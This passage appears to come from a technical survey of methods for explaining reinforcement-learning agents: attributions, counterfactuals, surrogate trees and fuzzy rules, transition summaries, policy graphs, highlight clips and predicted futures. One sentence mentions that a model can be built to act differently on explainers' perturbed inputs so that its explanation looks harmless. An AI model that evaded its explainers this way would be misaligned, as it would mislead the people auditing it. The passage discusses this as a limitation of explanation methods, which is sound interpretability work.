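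In the road-sign example, each action costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. From the first junction both turns lead to the goal by equally long routes. At the second junction, the wrong turn takes the car off the map. The direction and the distance get equal credit throughout, so one number per cell is enough:

| Credit to each input | Probability of the turn taken | Estimated return | Actual return |
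|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +0.25 | +2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect how well it does. The estimate falls there only because the sign shows that the car is still far from the goal. At the second junction, a car without a sign would turn the wrong way half the time, and its expected score would be 4 points instead of 9. The two inputs share the difference of 5.

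People easily mistake an attribution of the value estimate for an explanation of what helps the agent succeed. Beechey and colleagues (2023) give two small examples of this error. In a grid where the best move is always north, the agent would earn 8 points from the starting row whatever it could see. Attributing its value estimate still gives the vertical coordinate −0.5, because learning that coordinate lowers the expected return from 8.5 to 8. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, every game the agent plays well ends in a draw, so the estimate is always zero and no square gets any credit. Yet the agent loses unless it notices the two marks its opponent has lined up, and attributing the outcome instead gives those two squares the most credit.

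Attributing the action can mislead in a similar way. In another of their grids, the horizontal coordinate raises the probability of the best move more than the vertical one does, but the two matter equally for the return, because the horizontal coordinate also raises the probability of the worst move. Extra information can also make an agent perform worse, as when a taxi agent knows the passenger's destination but not where the passenger is waiting. It becomes more likely to drive to the destination too soon, so the destination contributes negatively.

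The three targets also differ in the access they require. Explaining behaviour takes only queries to the agent and a record of visited states. Explaining predictions requires the agent's own value estimate, which a strict black box doesn't reveal, or an estimate fitted to logged returns. Explaining outcomes requires control of the environment or a good simulator. It also requires an assumption about how the agent would act with an input missing, since the real agent never does. If Beechey and colleagues assume that the car turns at random whenever it can't see the arrow, the arrow gets all 5 points at the second junction and the distance gets none.

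### Conclusions that attributions don't support

Two controllers can both push with −5 at a lean of 10 degrees, one because it has reached its limit of 5 and the other because it follows u = −0.5x. If the baseline is upright and the lean is the only input, any attribution method whose contributions add up to the total must assign −5 to the lean in both cases. But one more degree of lean would leave the first push unchanged and strengthen the second by 0.5. The attributions don't show this difference, but querying each controller at 10 and 11 degrees would.

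*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose contributions add up to the total and combine linearly across models. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as inferring how the output responds to small changes in an input. This worst-case result doesn't show that a particular attribution is wrong, but it means that the four conditions, however reasonable, don't guarantee that the attributions can be used to answer a practical question. The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then querying the model about it directly. For the two controllers above, LIME with a narrow width would also succeed, since it would give slopes of 0 and −0.5.

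A *saliency map* shows an attribution over an image by highlighting the most influential pixels. Researchers often use these maps for agents that play video games, and interpret a bright patch around an object as an explanation of the agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed these explanations and found that many were subjective and unfalsifiable. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction and testing it by intervening on the game. For example, if the agent relies on the displayed score, changing that score should change how it plays. Based on their evidence from Atari games, they concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but don't establish them. The same caution applies to Shapley values and LIME coefficients, which also summarize responses to altered inputs.

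Someone who wants to hide how a model behaves can build the model to act differently on the artificial inputs that perturbation-based explainers use, so that the explanation looks harmless.

### The smallest change that alters the action

Suppose one robot brakes only if an obstacle is close and the robot is moving fast, while another brakes if either is true. When both are true, both robots brake. With "far and slow" as the baseline, the two conditions have equal Shapley values, and these values are the same for both robots. However, slowing down would stop the first robot from braking and would make no difference to the second. A counterfactual explanation distinguishes the robots because it gives the smallest change that would alter the action, which is one condition for the first robot and both for the second.

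*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses exact search to explain what an agent does in a given state. The method applies to deterministic policies whose states consist of separate discrete variables. The explainer first chooses these variables and labels each as numerical or categorical. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in the numerical variables, plus 1 for every categorical variable that differs. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1.

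The search starts from the state s and queries the policy at all neighbouring states. It continues through states where the action is the same as at s, and records any state where the action differs without searching past it. The connected set of states with the same action is the *robustness region*, and the recorded states closest to s are the *minimal counterfactuals*. The search can't miss any of these, because every state closer to s than the nearest counterfactual has the original action, so the region extends right up to them. In a large state space, the explainer can stop once the search has finished the layer in which the first counterfactual appears.

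The main test uses a taxi on a grid of 25 cells. There are 500 states, each defined by the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. Elashkin and Grumberg compare an untrained agent, a half-trained one and a nearly optimal one.

In the first state examined, the taxi is where the passenger is waiting. The untrained agent drives north into a wall, and its region contains 9 states with no obvious connection. Both trained agents pick up the passenger, each with a region of only 3 states that differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell, or the passenger to another stop, changes the action to driving, as it should under a sensible pickup rule.

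In the second state, the taxi still has to drive to the passenger. The half-trained agent goes north, away from the passenger, and any single change to the state makes it do something else, so its region contains only that state. The nearly optimal agent goes south and would do the same throughout a region of 125 states, a quarter of the total.

The size of the region is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agent ought to do. A small region suggests competence at the pickup but confusion on the road. The same problem arises in Elashkin and Grumberg's other test, where an agent walks to a goal in an empty room. In one state it moves forward with a region of 16 states, and in another with a region of only 2. They interpret the second result as brittleness and a lack of confidence. That may be right, but an empty room can have several equally short routes, and an agent loses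 nothing by switching between them from cell to cell.

The search queries the policy at every state in a region, so the region describes the policy exactly, without relying on an imitation that could be inaccurate. The results still depend on how the explainer chooses to measure distance. In the taxi example, moving the taxi by one cell counts as much as moving the passenger across town. Some of the states also can't occur, since only 404 of the 500 are reachable. For an agent that sees raw pixels, one-unit changes to the input would mean little to a person. A controller with continuous actions, like the pole's, pushes differently after almost any change in state, so the explainer would first have to decide how large a difference in the push counts as a different action.

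### Counterfactuals for moving bicycles

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) run a larger test of counterfactuals in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. Their agent works in a simulation with five stations and 38 state variables, modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. At each step it chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many bikes to move, up to 10. It loses 100 points for each bike a station is short of and 0.01 for each bike it moves.

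The study compared four methods. GANterfactual-RL trains a generator on half a million examples to turn a state into a realistic one where the agent would act differently. The other three are versions of RACCER, which looks for counterfactuals by running the environment. RACCER prefers states that are a few actions away, that those actions reliably lead to, and that the policy is likely to reach. The basic version uses a tree search. RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary algorithm to find future events that would change the agent's decision, and RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm to find past actions that would have led to a different decision.

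The methods were tested on 100 states with a large gap between the best and the worst action, picked from 306 that occurred while the agent was running. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of these 100 states.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | about 16 hours | none | none | none |
| Time per counterfactual | under 1 millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
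| Share of variables changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A counterfactual counted as plausible if it broke none of three rules about station capacity, such as the rule that a station can't hold more bikes than it has docks. The RACCER methods pass automatically because they only return states the simulator has produced. They require a simulator that can be reset to any earlier state, and the team had to add that function to theirs.

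These explanations are much less tidy than those for the taxi, because even the best method changes about 12 of the 38 variables on average. The reader has to guess which changes mattered. Some of this is unavoidable, since the variables of a real system move together and a state that differs in only one of them may be impossible. Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any change of action as an answer, so a state in which the agent moves six bikes instead of seven between the same stations would qualify. Someone who asks why the agent took bikes from station 2 probably wants to know why it didn't take them from a different station. Gajcin and colleagues did not measure how the explanations affect users, which they name as a limitation.

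### A readable copy of the whole policy

An explainer can fit one surrogate to the whole policy and use it to explain the action in any state, rather than explaining each state separately. The surrogate is most often a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the lean is above 1 degree, and gives an action at each final branch, or leaf. Saulières lists 34 works that fit a readable surrogate to an agent's policy. Half of them use decision trees, and most of the others use graphs or short programs.

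A tree built the obvious way, by fitting it to a log of the agent's states and actions, can be wrong about states outside the log. Suppose the controller u = −0.8x keeps the falling pole within 2 degrees, and the tree's outermost leaf covers leans above 1 degree with a push of −1.2, the average of what the controller did there. The tree cannot extrapolate, so it gives the same push at 8 degrees. The pole would then move to 1.1·8 − 0.5·1.2 = 8.2 degrees and keep falling. The real controller, even with its limit of 5, would bring it to 6.3 degrees.

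*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this problem with a method called VIPER. VIPER first fits a tree to the agent's own runs. It then runs the tree in the environment, labels each state the tree reaches with the action the original agent would take there, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. The data therefore come to include the states that the tree's own mistakes lead to. After several rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that earns the most reward.

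VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more return. The weight of a state is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s,u) of any action there, which is the return lost by taking the worst action instead of following the agent. This lets a small tree use its few splits on the states where the choice of action matters most. Computing the weights requires the agent's value estimates, but a strict black box gives only its actions. Without those values, an explainer can leave the states unweighted or estimate the returns from rollouts.

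VIPER was designed to produce a policy that software can verify, for instance by proving that it is stable. The proof applies only to the tree, so it protects people if the tree replaces the network, but it proves nothing about the network if the network keeps running and the tree is used only to explain it. Saulières also counts 54 works that avoid this problem by learning a readable policy from the start. Beechey and colleagues object that this often limits how complex a policy can be, so they prefer to explain the agent after training.

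### Agreement per step and behaviour in the loop

A surrogate that chooses the same action as the agent in 99 per cent of steps can still differ from it at least once in most runs of 100 steps. If the disagreements are independent, the chance of none in 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the surrogate differs from the agent in about 63 per cent of such runs.

A stable control loop may absorb an error, but in a fragile one a single wrong action can lead to states that the surrogate never saw in training, where its accuracy may be far below 99 per cent. In the extreme case where the surrogate disagrees once in 1,000 steps and never gets back on track, it will spend an average of about 5 steps off course in a run of 100 steps and about 19 in a run of 200, nearly four times as many. Real disagreements are also unlikely to be independent, because they tend to cluster in unusual or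 difficult states. These states contribute little to an average over ordinary driving or balancing, but may determine whether the agent crashes.

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) presents a surrogate built with this problem in mind. It consists of fuzzy rules of the form "if the speed is positive and the angle is neutral, then the force is given by this linear formula". An angle might count as 70 per cent neutral and 30 per cent positive, so a rule can apply partly. The surrogate averages the results of all the rules' formulas, weighting each by how far its rule applies.

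One version, the "universe" explainer, covers the controller's whole range. Yin and colleagues also train local explainers for particular starting states, in three steps. They first fit the controller's actions near the starting state, for example for 2,000 iterations. Because the run may leave that neighbourhood, they then add some data from the whole range and train for about 500 more. Finally, they run the closed loop once with the controller and once with the explainer, and train for about 50 iterations to reduce both the difference between the two trajectories and the error in the actions. Only this last step needs a model of the environment. To cover a region of states, they combine several local explainers into a "domain" explainer, using either fixed weights or fuzzy rules that vary the weights across the region.

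They tested all of these on a controller for a pendulum on a cart, averaging over 50 starting states. The errors are root mean squares:

| Explainer | Error in the force | Error in the angle, in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Local, after step 1 | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Local, after step 2 | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| Local, after step 3 | 2.5 | 0.0012 |
| Domain, fixed weights | 11.9 | 0.0012 |
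| Domain, fuzzy rules | 1.6 | 0.0007 |

The first step makes the surrogate's forces about twenty times more accurate than the universe explainer's, but the pendulum it controls strays slightly further from the real one. The second step makes the forces less accurate near the starting state but cuts the error in the loop by a factor of seven. If the explainer had considered only the forces, it would have stopped after step 1 and chosen the surrogate in the table that is worst at predicting where the pendulum goes. This is a single, simple system, but the result fits the arithmetic above, because accuracy near the starting state doesn't help much once the system has moved to other states.

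The framework also reports a "salience" for each input, which is its average coefficient across the rules. For the pendulum, speed has a higher salience than angle, and Yin and colleagues infer that the controller responds mainly to motion. These averages depend on the units unless the inputs share a common scale. An angle's coefficient would be 57 times smaller in degrees than in radians. A language model then writes up the rules as a report, which for the pendulum includes the claim that the forces drive it back upright. The rules list only forces, so they aren't enough by themselves to establish this, just as the pole's log wasn't enough to distinguish the falling pole from the self-righting one.

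In Yin and colleagues' second, harder test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting three obstacles. They reduced the network's 14 inputs to 5 readable ones, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and compared explanations at 100 places on each of four maps. Their fuzzy surrogate accounted for 74 to 80 per cent of the variance in the robot's steering, compared with 24 to 29 per cent for LIME's linear surrogate. They define *faithfulness* as the correlation between an input's score and the approximate effect of that input on the output. On this measure, their method averaged 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for SHAP and 0.45 to 0.52 for LIME. The lead over SHAP is small on one of the maps, at 0.61 against 0.59, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 for both.

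The surrogate fits steering much better than a straight line does, but it still misses at least a fifth of the variation. It also does not distinguish a left turn from an equally sharp right turn, because Yin and colleagues defined steering as the absolute difference between the two wheel commands. Their explanations can therefore show what makes the robot turn sharply, but not why it passes an obstacle on one side rather than the other.

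## Summarising how behaviour unfolds over time

Suppose a robot on a straight track always drives towards the farther of two chargers. Any single action is easy to explain correctly. For example, the robot moves right because the charger on the right is farther away. But once it passes the midpoint, the other charger is farther away and it turns back, so it shuttles around the middle until its battery is empty. This pattern doesn't appear in any attribution, counterfactual or rule for a single step. The rule implies it, but a reader has to imagine the robot following the rule in its environment to see that.

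A summary over time describes where the agent goes, in what order, and where it ends up. The simplest summary is a complete recording, but recordings are long and mostly uneventful, so the methods below omit most of the behaviour. They differ in what they omit, and some omissions can mislead.

### Contrastive spatiotemporal abstraction

Bewley and colleagues wanted a summary of what tends to happen next from a given state and how this changed during training. Their method starts from a log of records (i, s, s′), where s and s′ are successive states and i identifies the version of the policy in use. It divides the state space into m regions, called *abstract states*, and the training period into n time windows. Each abstract state is a box with sides parallel to the axes, so a person can read it as a list of ranges, such as "lean between 2 and 5 degrees, speed below zero".

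For any set of boxes, the explainer counts policy i's steps from box X to box Y and divides by the policy's total number of steps. This gives the joint transition probability J(X,Y), the chance that a step picked at random from the policy's log starts in X and ends in Y. Dividing the same count by the number of steps that start in X gives the conditional probability of moving to Y from X. The conditional probabilities define a Markov chain over the boxes, which is small enough to draw as a diagram. If runs can end, the chain has an extra "finished" state.

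There are endless ways to draw the boxes. Bewley and colleagues follow philosophers and psychologists who hold that explanations work by contrast, so they look for boxes that bring out the differences between policies. They measure these differences with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

JSD = H(Σ ρ(i)·J(i)) − Σ ρ(i)·H(J(i))

Here J(i) is the set of joint probabilities for policy i, and ρ(i) is the weight the explainer gives that policy. H is the entropy, −Σ J·ln J, which measures how widely a distribution spreads over its outcomes. The divergence is zero if all the policies have the same joint probabilities. It equals the average information that a single transition gives about which policy produced it.

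The full objective subtracts a price for complexity:

JSD − α·(m − 1) − β·(n − 1)

The objective subtracts α for each extra box and β for each extra window. Without these penalties, the best summary would put every state in its own box, because dividing a box never lowers the divergence. Bewley and colleagues argue that the divergence grows more slowly than the number of boxes, perhaps roughly as the logarithm of that number. The box penalty grows in proportion to the number of boxes, so the objective peaks at a finite number.

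The algorithm begins with one box around the whole state space. It tries every candidate cut through every box along every dimension, makes the one that raises the divergence most, and repeats this until no cut gains more than α. It then keeps the boxes fixed and cuts the training period into windows in the same way, until no cut gains more than β. It uses windows because a learning agent's policy changes constantly, and a single episode contains too few transitions to estimate the probabilities. The method averages the joint probabilities over all the episodes in each window. The gain from cutting a window in two is the window's share of the total weight times the divergence between the two parts, so cutting a period in which behaviour stayed the same gains nothing.

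### One split worked through

Take an early and a late policy with equal weights, and a candidate cut that divides the state space into A and B:

| | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early policy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.194 |
| Late policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.940 |
| Average of the two | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.136 |

The divergence is 1.136 − (1.194 + 0.940)/2 = 0.069. Before the split it was zero, because every transition went from the only box to itself. With α = 0.05, the gain exceeds the penalty, so the algorithm keeps the split. With α = 0.07, it would leave the space undivided, and the summary would show no difference between the policies.

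The largest possible divergence between two equally weighted policies is ln 2, or about 0.693, so with this split one transition provides, on average, about a tenth of the information needed to identify the policy. If a step stays within A, the probability that it came from the early policy is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent. A step across the border gives no information, since both policies cross equally often. The conditional probabilities are easier to interpret. From A, the early policy stays in A 80 per cent of the time and the late policy 50 per cent. The share of steps that start in A falls from a half under the early policy to a fifth under the late one.

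The objective uses joint probabilities, so it also depends on how often the agent visits each place. In tasks with short episodes, two identical policies can have different joint probabilities just because one started more often in B. Their conditional probabilities would still be the same, so checking those can prevent a false conclusion that the agent has changed.

Making one cut at a time can also miss a pattern that takes two cuts to reveal. For example, one agent in a square room might jump back and forth between random points in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, while another does the same between the top-right and bottom-left quarters. The agents never enter the same quarter, but they have the same transition probabilities under any single horizontal or vertical cut, so the algorithm would make no cuts and leave the room as one box.

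### A maze and a lunar lander

Bewley and colleagues tried the method on two learning agents, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.01 for both. One agent moves a marker through a maze, around two horizontal walls, to a goal worth 100 points and tries to avoid a region with a 100-point penalty. From a log of 750 episodes, the algorithm produced 12 abstract states and 10 time windows. Its first and third cuts fell exactly along the walls, although it had no information about where they were. Getting past the walls was a large part of what the agent had to learn, so transition probabilities changed most there. One abstract state covers a junction at the upper wall where the agent had to learn a sharp right turn.

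The maze summary also shows temporary failures that an average over training would hide. In the sixth window, the agent often got stuck below the upper wall, and in two separate periods it failed to leave the bottom-left corner. By the last window, it moved towards the goal more often and into dead ends less often.

In LunarLander, a standard test problem, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. Bewley and colleagues ran a random policy for 250 episodes, then switched on learning for another 250. The method found 12 abstract states and 6 time windows, and placed every time cut in the learning phase. A random policy doesn't change, so a cut in the first half would have been a mistake. Of the 11 cuts in the state space, 8 concerned horizontal position or speed. Bewley and colleagues attribute this to gravity, which dominates the vertical motion and so leaves less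 for learning to change. For each window, they also select the real episode that best fits its Markov chain, so that a viewer can watch a concrete example.

These are illustrations with one agent per task, and Bewley and colleagues interpret the diagrams themselves. They report no user study, so it is unknown whether the summaries would help other people understand the agents. In both experiments the environment stayed the same, so any change in behaviour had to come from the agent. But the data omit actions, so if a robot began to move differently, a summary of its log could not show whether its policy had changed or the floor had become more slippery. Bewley and colleagues suggest adding actions and rewards to the state space in future work.

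### When merged states mislead

Merging states can make a summary predict behaviour that never occurs. Suppose an agent cycles through states 1, 2 and 3, and a summary merges states 1 and 2 into A and renames state 3 as B. The real sequence is A, A, B, repeated. Half of the steps that start in A lead to A and half lead to B, so the summary gives each a probability of 1/2. It therefore predicts that each time the agent enters A, it has a 1/2 chance of leaving after one step and a 1/4 chance (1/2 × 1/2) of staying for at least three, although the real agent always stays for exactly two.

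The merged summary does correctly predict that the agent spends two thirds of its time in A and that a visit to A lasts two steps on average. A merged summary can therefore get averages right and still be wrong about sequences, which matters if we want to know how long the agent can stay in a dangerous region.

The condition that prevents such errors is *lumpability*. A Markov chain is lumpable for a given set of abstract states if, for every two states s and t in the same abstract state and for every abstract state Y,

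P(next state is in Y | s) = P(next state is in Y | t)

In words, all the states merged into one abstract state must have the same probability of leading to each abstract state. The sequence of abstract states is then a Markov chain, whatever state the agent starts in. The merger above breaks this condition because state 1 always leads to A and state 2 never does. An agent that cycles through four states satisfies it if the summary merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both states in each pair always lead to the other pair, so the summary correctly predicts that the pairs alternate.

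Regions of a continuous state space rarely satisfy the condition exactly. If the pole's lean shrinks by 30% at every step, a lean of 10 degrees is still between 5 and 10 degrees one step later, but a lean of 7 degrees is not. No run stays in this region for more than two steps, yet a Markov chain over regions would allow a stay of any length.

An explainer can look for violations in the log by checking whether the previous abstract state helps predict the next one. In the three-state cycle, an agent that has just come from B always stays in A for one more step, and an agent that was already in A always leaves. Recording the last two abstract states instead of one would fix that summary completely. But passing the check doesn't prove lumpability, because the next step may depend on something further back.

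Bewley and colleagues optimise their boxes to distinguish policies, not to be lumpable. They also warn that the abstract chain is a compressed model estimated from limited data. Their diagrams are therefore safer for comparing how often an agent makes a particular move in different periods than for predicting long sequences of moves.

### Policy graphs

Policy graphs add the agent's actions to such diagrams. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) groups states from which the agent will behave alike, now and later. Each group becomes a node labelled with the action the agent takes there, and each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving to another node.

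Checking all future behaviour directly would take too much computation, so Topin and Veloso use the value estimate V(s) as a substitute. They first sort the logged states by the action that the current policy takes, and discard any record where the logged action was different. Each state is described by yes-or-no features. Within a group, the importance of a feature is

(average V without the feature − average V with it) × √(p·(1 − p))

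where p is the share of states that have the feature. If half the states in a group have it, and the average value is 8 with it and 4 without it, the importance is 2 in absolute terms. The algorithm repeatedly splits the group with the most important feature, until every importance is below a threshold. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of transitions and to the square of the number of features.

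States with equal values don't always lead to the same behaviour. Suppose two corridors each lead to the goal in ten steps, but one bends left and the other right. The agent enters either one by moving forward, so the current action and the value are the same at both entrances. The algorithm may therefore merge them, although the agent will soon turn in opposite directions. Topin and Veloso assume that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. They acknowledge that this causes some error when the environment is random, but consider the error small in practice.

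*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) makes these graphs easier to read by labelling the nodes in plain language. The method collects up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and arranges similar states in a tree of clusters, which can be cut at different heights to give a coarser or finer graph. It chooses the height that minimises the sum of the error in the graph's predicted values, the average uncertainty about the action within a cluster, and a penalty on the number of clusters. The user supplies simple descriptions, such as "moving left slowly", and the method labels each cluster with the descriptions that are true of enough of its states.

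They tested the graphs on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. Online workers saw a picture of the car and a graph, and had to choose the node that matched the picture, then predict the agent's next action. The table gives the share of correct answers, and includes an earlier graph method by Zahavy and colleagues that illustrates nodes with images.

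| Graph shown | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not asked | 3% | not asked |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| McCalmon and colleagues | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract's figures of 80 per cent, against 10 per cent for the next best method, cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest to answer. A lead of 70 to 16 is still large, but much of it probably comes from the labels, because it is hard to match a picture to a node without them. The workers also learned the correct node before they chose the action, so the second question mainly tested whether they could read the action off the graph.

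McCalmon and colleagues checked their graphs by measuring how often the agent took the action that the graph gave, over about 2,000 steps per task. Their graphs did about as well as the other two kinds, or better, in every task but one. This check doesn't test the arrows, so a graph could give the right action at every node and still predict impossible sequences, like the three A's in a row above. Anyone using a policy graph to predict where the agent will go should also compare its predicted sequences with new runs.

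Like VIPER, both methods need more than behaviour. Topin and Veloso use the agent's value estimates, and McCalmon and colleagues use these together with its action probabilities or Q-values.

### Selected clips

Another way to shorten a recording is to show only the most important moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s,u) − min Q(s,u)

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions u. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, this equals the weight that VIPER gives to a state when it fits a decision tree. The algorithm watches the agent in simulation and keeps the most important states it has seen, each in a short clip with the steps before and after. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two,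 so the clips are less repetitive.

Amir and Amir tested the clips on three agents that play a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored on average 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants saw five clips of each of two agents, without the scores, and chose which agent should play for them. They received a small bonus for picking the better one.

In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. Opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. The advantage over random clips was clear only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. In the second experiment, with 48 participants,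 people did better overall with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and the diverse version helped them distinguish the two weakest agents. One of its clips showed ghosts catching the agent trained for 200 episodes.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may not realise how much it leaves out.

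The importance score also has weaknesses. If the three actions in a state are worth 10, 9 and −50 points, the state's importance is 60, although only an absurd action does much harm. A state whose actions are worth 10, 2 and 1 scores only 9, even though both alternatives are clearly worse than the best action. Amir and Amir note that the score may not make sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. They also warn that a poor agent may misjudge which states matter, and that clips don't show how often a situation arises. For example, a viewer who sees two crashes in five clips can't tell whether the agent crashes every day or once a year.

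Summarising agents separately can also hide the differences between them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may agree on which states are important and act alike in them, so their clips look the same. It proposes showing situations where the agents disagree. The resulting clips show a contrast, as Bewley and colleagues' boxes do, but the viewer still has to work out the general pattern from examples.

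Clips can also include explanations of single actions. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) added saliency maps, counterfactuals or a breakdown of the reward to HIGHLIGHTS summaries and tested the combinations in three user studies. He concluded that the summaries helped people understand the agents and trust them appropriately, and that interactive images worked better than video. People were still not very satisfied with the explanations.

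### Summaries written by language models

More recent work uses a language model to find the pattern. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a method that converts trajectories into structured text, which a language model then uses to summarise the agent's overall strategy. The paper's user study compares these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS clips.

A written summary can state a general pattern, such as "the agent collects the key before it approaches the door", that a viewer might not notice in five clips. It can also claim more than the evidence supports, as the language model's report on Yin and colleagues' pendulum did. Training text contains many descriptions of mazes and games, so a language model may describe what agents in mazes usually do instead of what this one did.

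The explainer can check many claims in such a summary by counting, for example by finding the share of logged runs in which the agent collected the key first if the summary says it usually does. To test whether the summary depends on the log, the explainer can include an agent with a strange habit, such as circling every room before leaving it, and see whether that habit appears in the summary. Claims about what the agent wants or is trying to do go beyond describing the log and need separate experiments.

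### Predicted futures

Someone who is about to let an agent act may care less about its general strategy than about what could happen next. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) generate a best-case, a worst-case and a most probable future from the current state. The agent follows its own policy in all three, and only the random events in the environment differ.

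They prove that finding the exact best or worst case is W[1]-hard in the number of steps, so it is unlikely that any algorithm can do this efficiently for long futures. They therefore approximate these cases by treating the environment as a second agent that chooses the random events, and training it by reinforcement learning either to help or to harm the first agent. For the most probable future, they pick the most likely event at each step.

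One test uses Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In the other, four drones try to cover as much ground as possible in wind without hitting trees or each other. To score a worst case, Saulières and colleagues compare it with 10,000 random runs from the same state and calculate the share that do not end worse, so a score of 1 means that no random run ended worse. The best case has a corresponding score.

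| Average score | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 grid, 7 starting states | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 grid, 20 starting states | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Drones, 30 starting positions | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On the larger lake, an average of about 17 per cent of random runs ended worse than the supposed worst case. Saulières and colleagues attribute this to starting states in a part of the lake that training rarely reached. But each run is only five steps long, with three possible slips at each step, so an explainer could try all 3⁵ = 243 sequences and find the true worst case.

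That isn't possible for the drones. If the wind pushes each of the four drones in one of four directions for six steps, there are up to 4²⁴ sequences, or about 280 trillion. So a high score shows only that the predicted worst case is among the worst outcomes that 10,000 runs are likely to produce, and much worse outcomes may exist.

Even the most probable future may be quite unlikely. The wind is most likely to blow to the right, with a probability of 0.4, so the chance that a drone meets this wind six times in a row is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4 per cent. Viewers should treat the most probable future as an example of an ordinary run, not as a forecast.

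Saulières and colleagues also built a lake that a careful agent can cross safely. The hostile environment learned nothing because no slip could put the trained agent in a hole. They take this as strong evidence that the policy is good. The evidence is convincing in a small grid, where anyone can check the policy by hand. In a larger task, a hostile environment may fail to learn either because the agent is safe or because harmful sequences are too rare to find during training. The method can therefore reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, which is also true of the queries that Casper and colleagues discuss.

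The method can explain a black-box agent because all it needs from the agent is its actions, but it also needs a simulator in which the explainer can choose the random events. Saulières and colleagues did not test whether people find the three futures helpful.

### Where runs end up

Many closed loops eventually settle into a pattern. An *attractor* is a set of states that the loop approaches from nearby and then doesn't leave. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that lead to it. If the attractor is the state the designers wanted, such as an upright pole, engineers often call its basin the *stability region*.

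Some attractors are cycles. Suppose a crude controller always pushes the self-righting pole towards upright with a force of 4, however small the lean. This pole has a = 0.9 and b = 0.25, half the falling pole's b, so each push changes the lean by 4 × 0.25 = 1 degree. The controller therefore overshoots when the pole is near upright, and the pole ends up swinging about 0.53 degrees to each side. The average lean is zero, so the pole would appear upright in a summary that reported only averages.

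To estimate a basin, the explainer starts runs from many different states and records where each one ends. With k = 0.8 and a maximum push of 5, the falling pole recovers from a start at 20 degrees but falls from a start at 30 degrees. The explainer can find the 25-degree border calculated earlier by repeatedly halving the interval between a start that recovers and one that falls, without knowing a, b or the limit on the push. The same controller brings the self-righting pole upright from any lean. A basin is therefore a property of the closed loop, and an estimate made in one environment may not hold in another.

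It takes many steps to see which way a run near the border will go, because the distance from 25 degrees grows by only 10 per cent per step. A run that starts at 24 degrees takes 31 steps before the lean is small enough for the controller to stop pushing at its limit, and one that starts at 24.9 degrees takes 55. In the second run, the pole still leans 24.3 degrees after 20 steps, and an explainer who stopped there might think it had settled.

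Random disturbances blur the border between starting points that lead to recovery and those that lead to a fall. If normally distributed gusts with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees hit the pole at every step, about 18 per cent of runs that start at 24 degrees end in a fall, compared with about two in a million from 20 degrees. The explainer then has to repeat each run many times and report a probability of recovery. If the agent has a memory, each starting point must also include the agent's history, since the same lean can lead to different outcomes depending on what came before.

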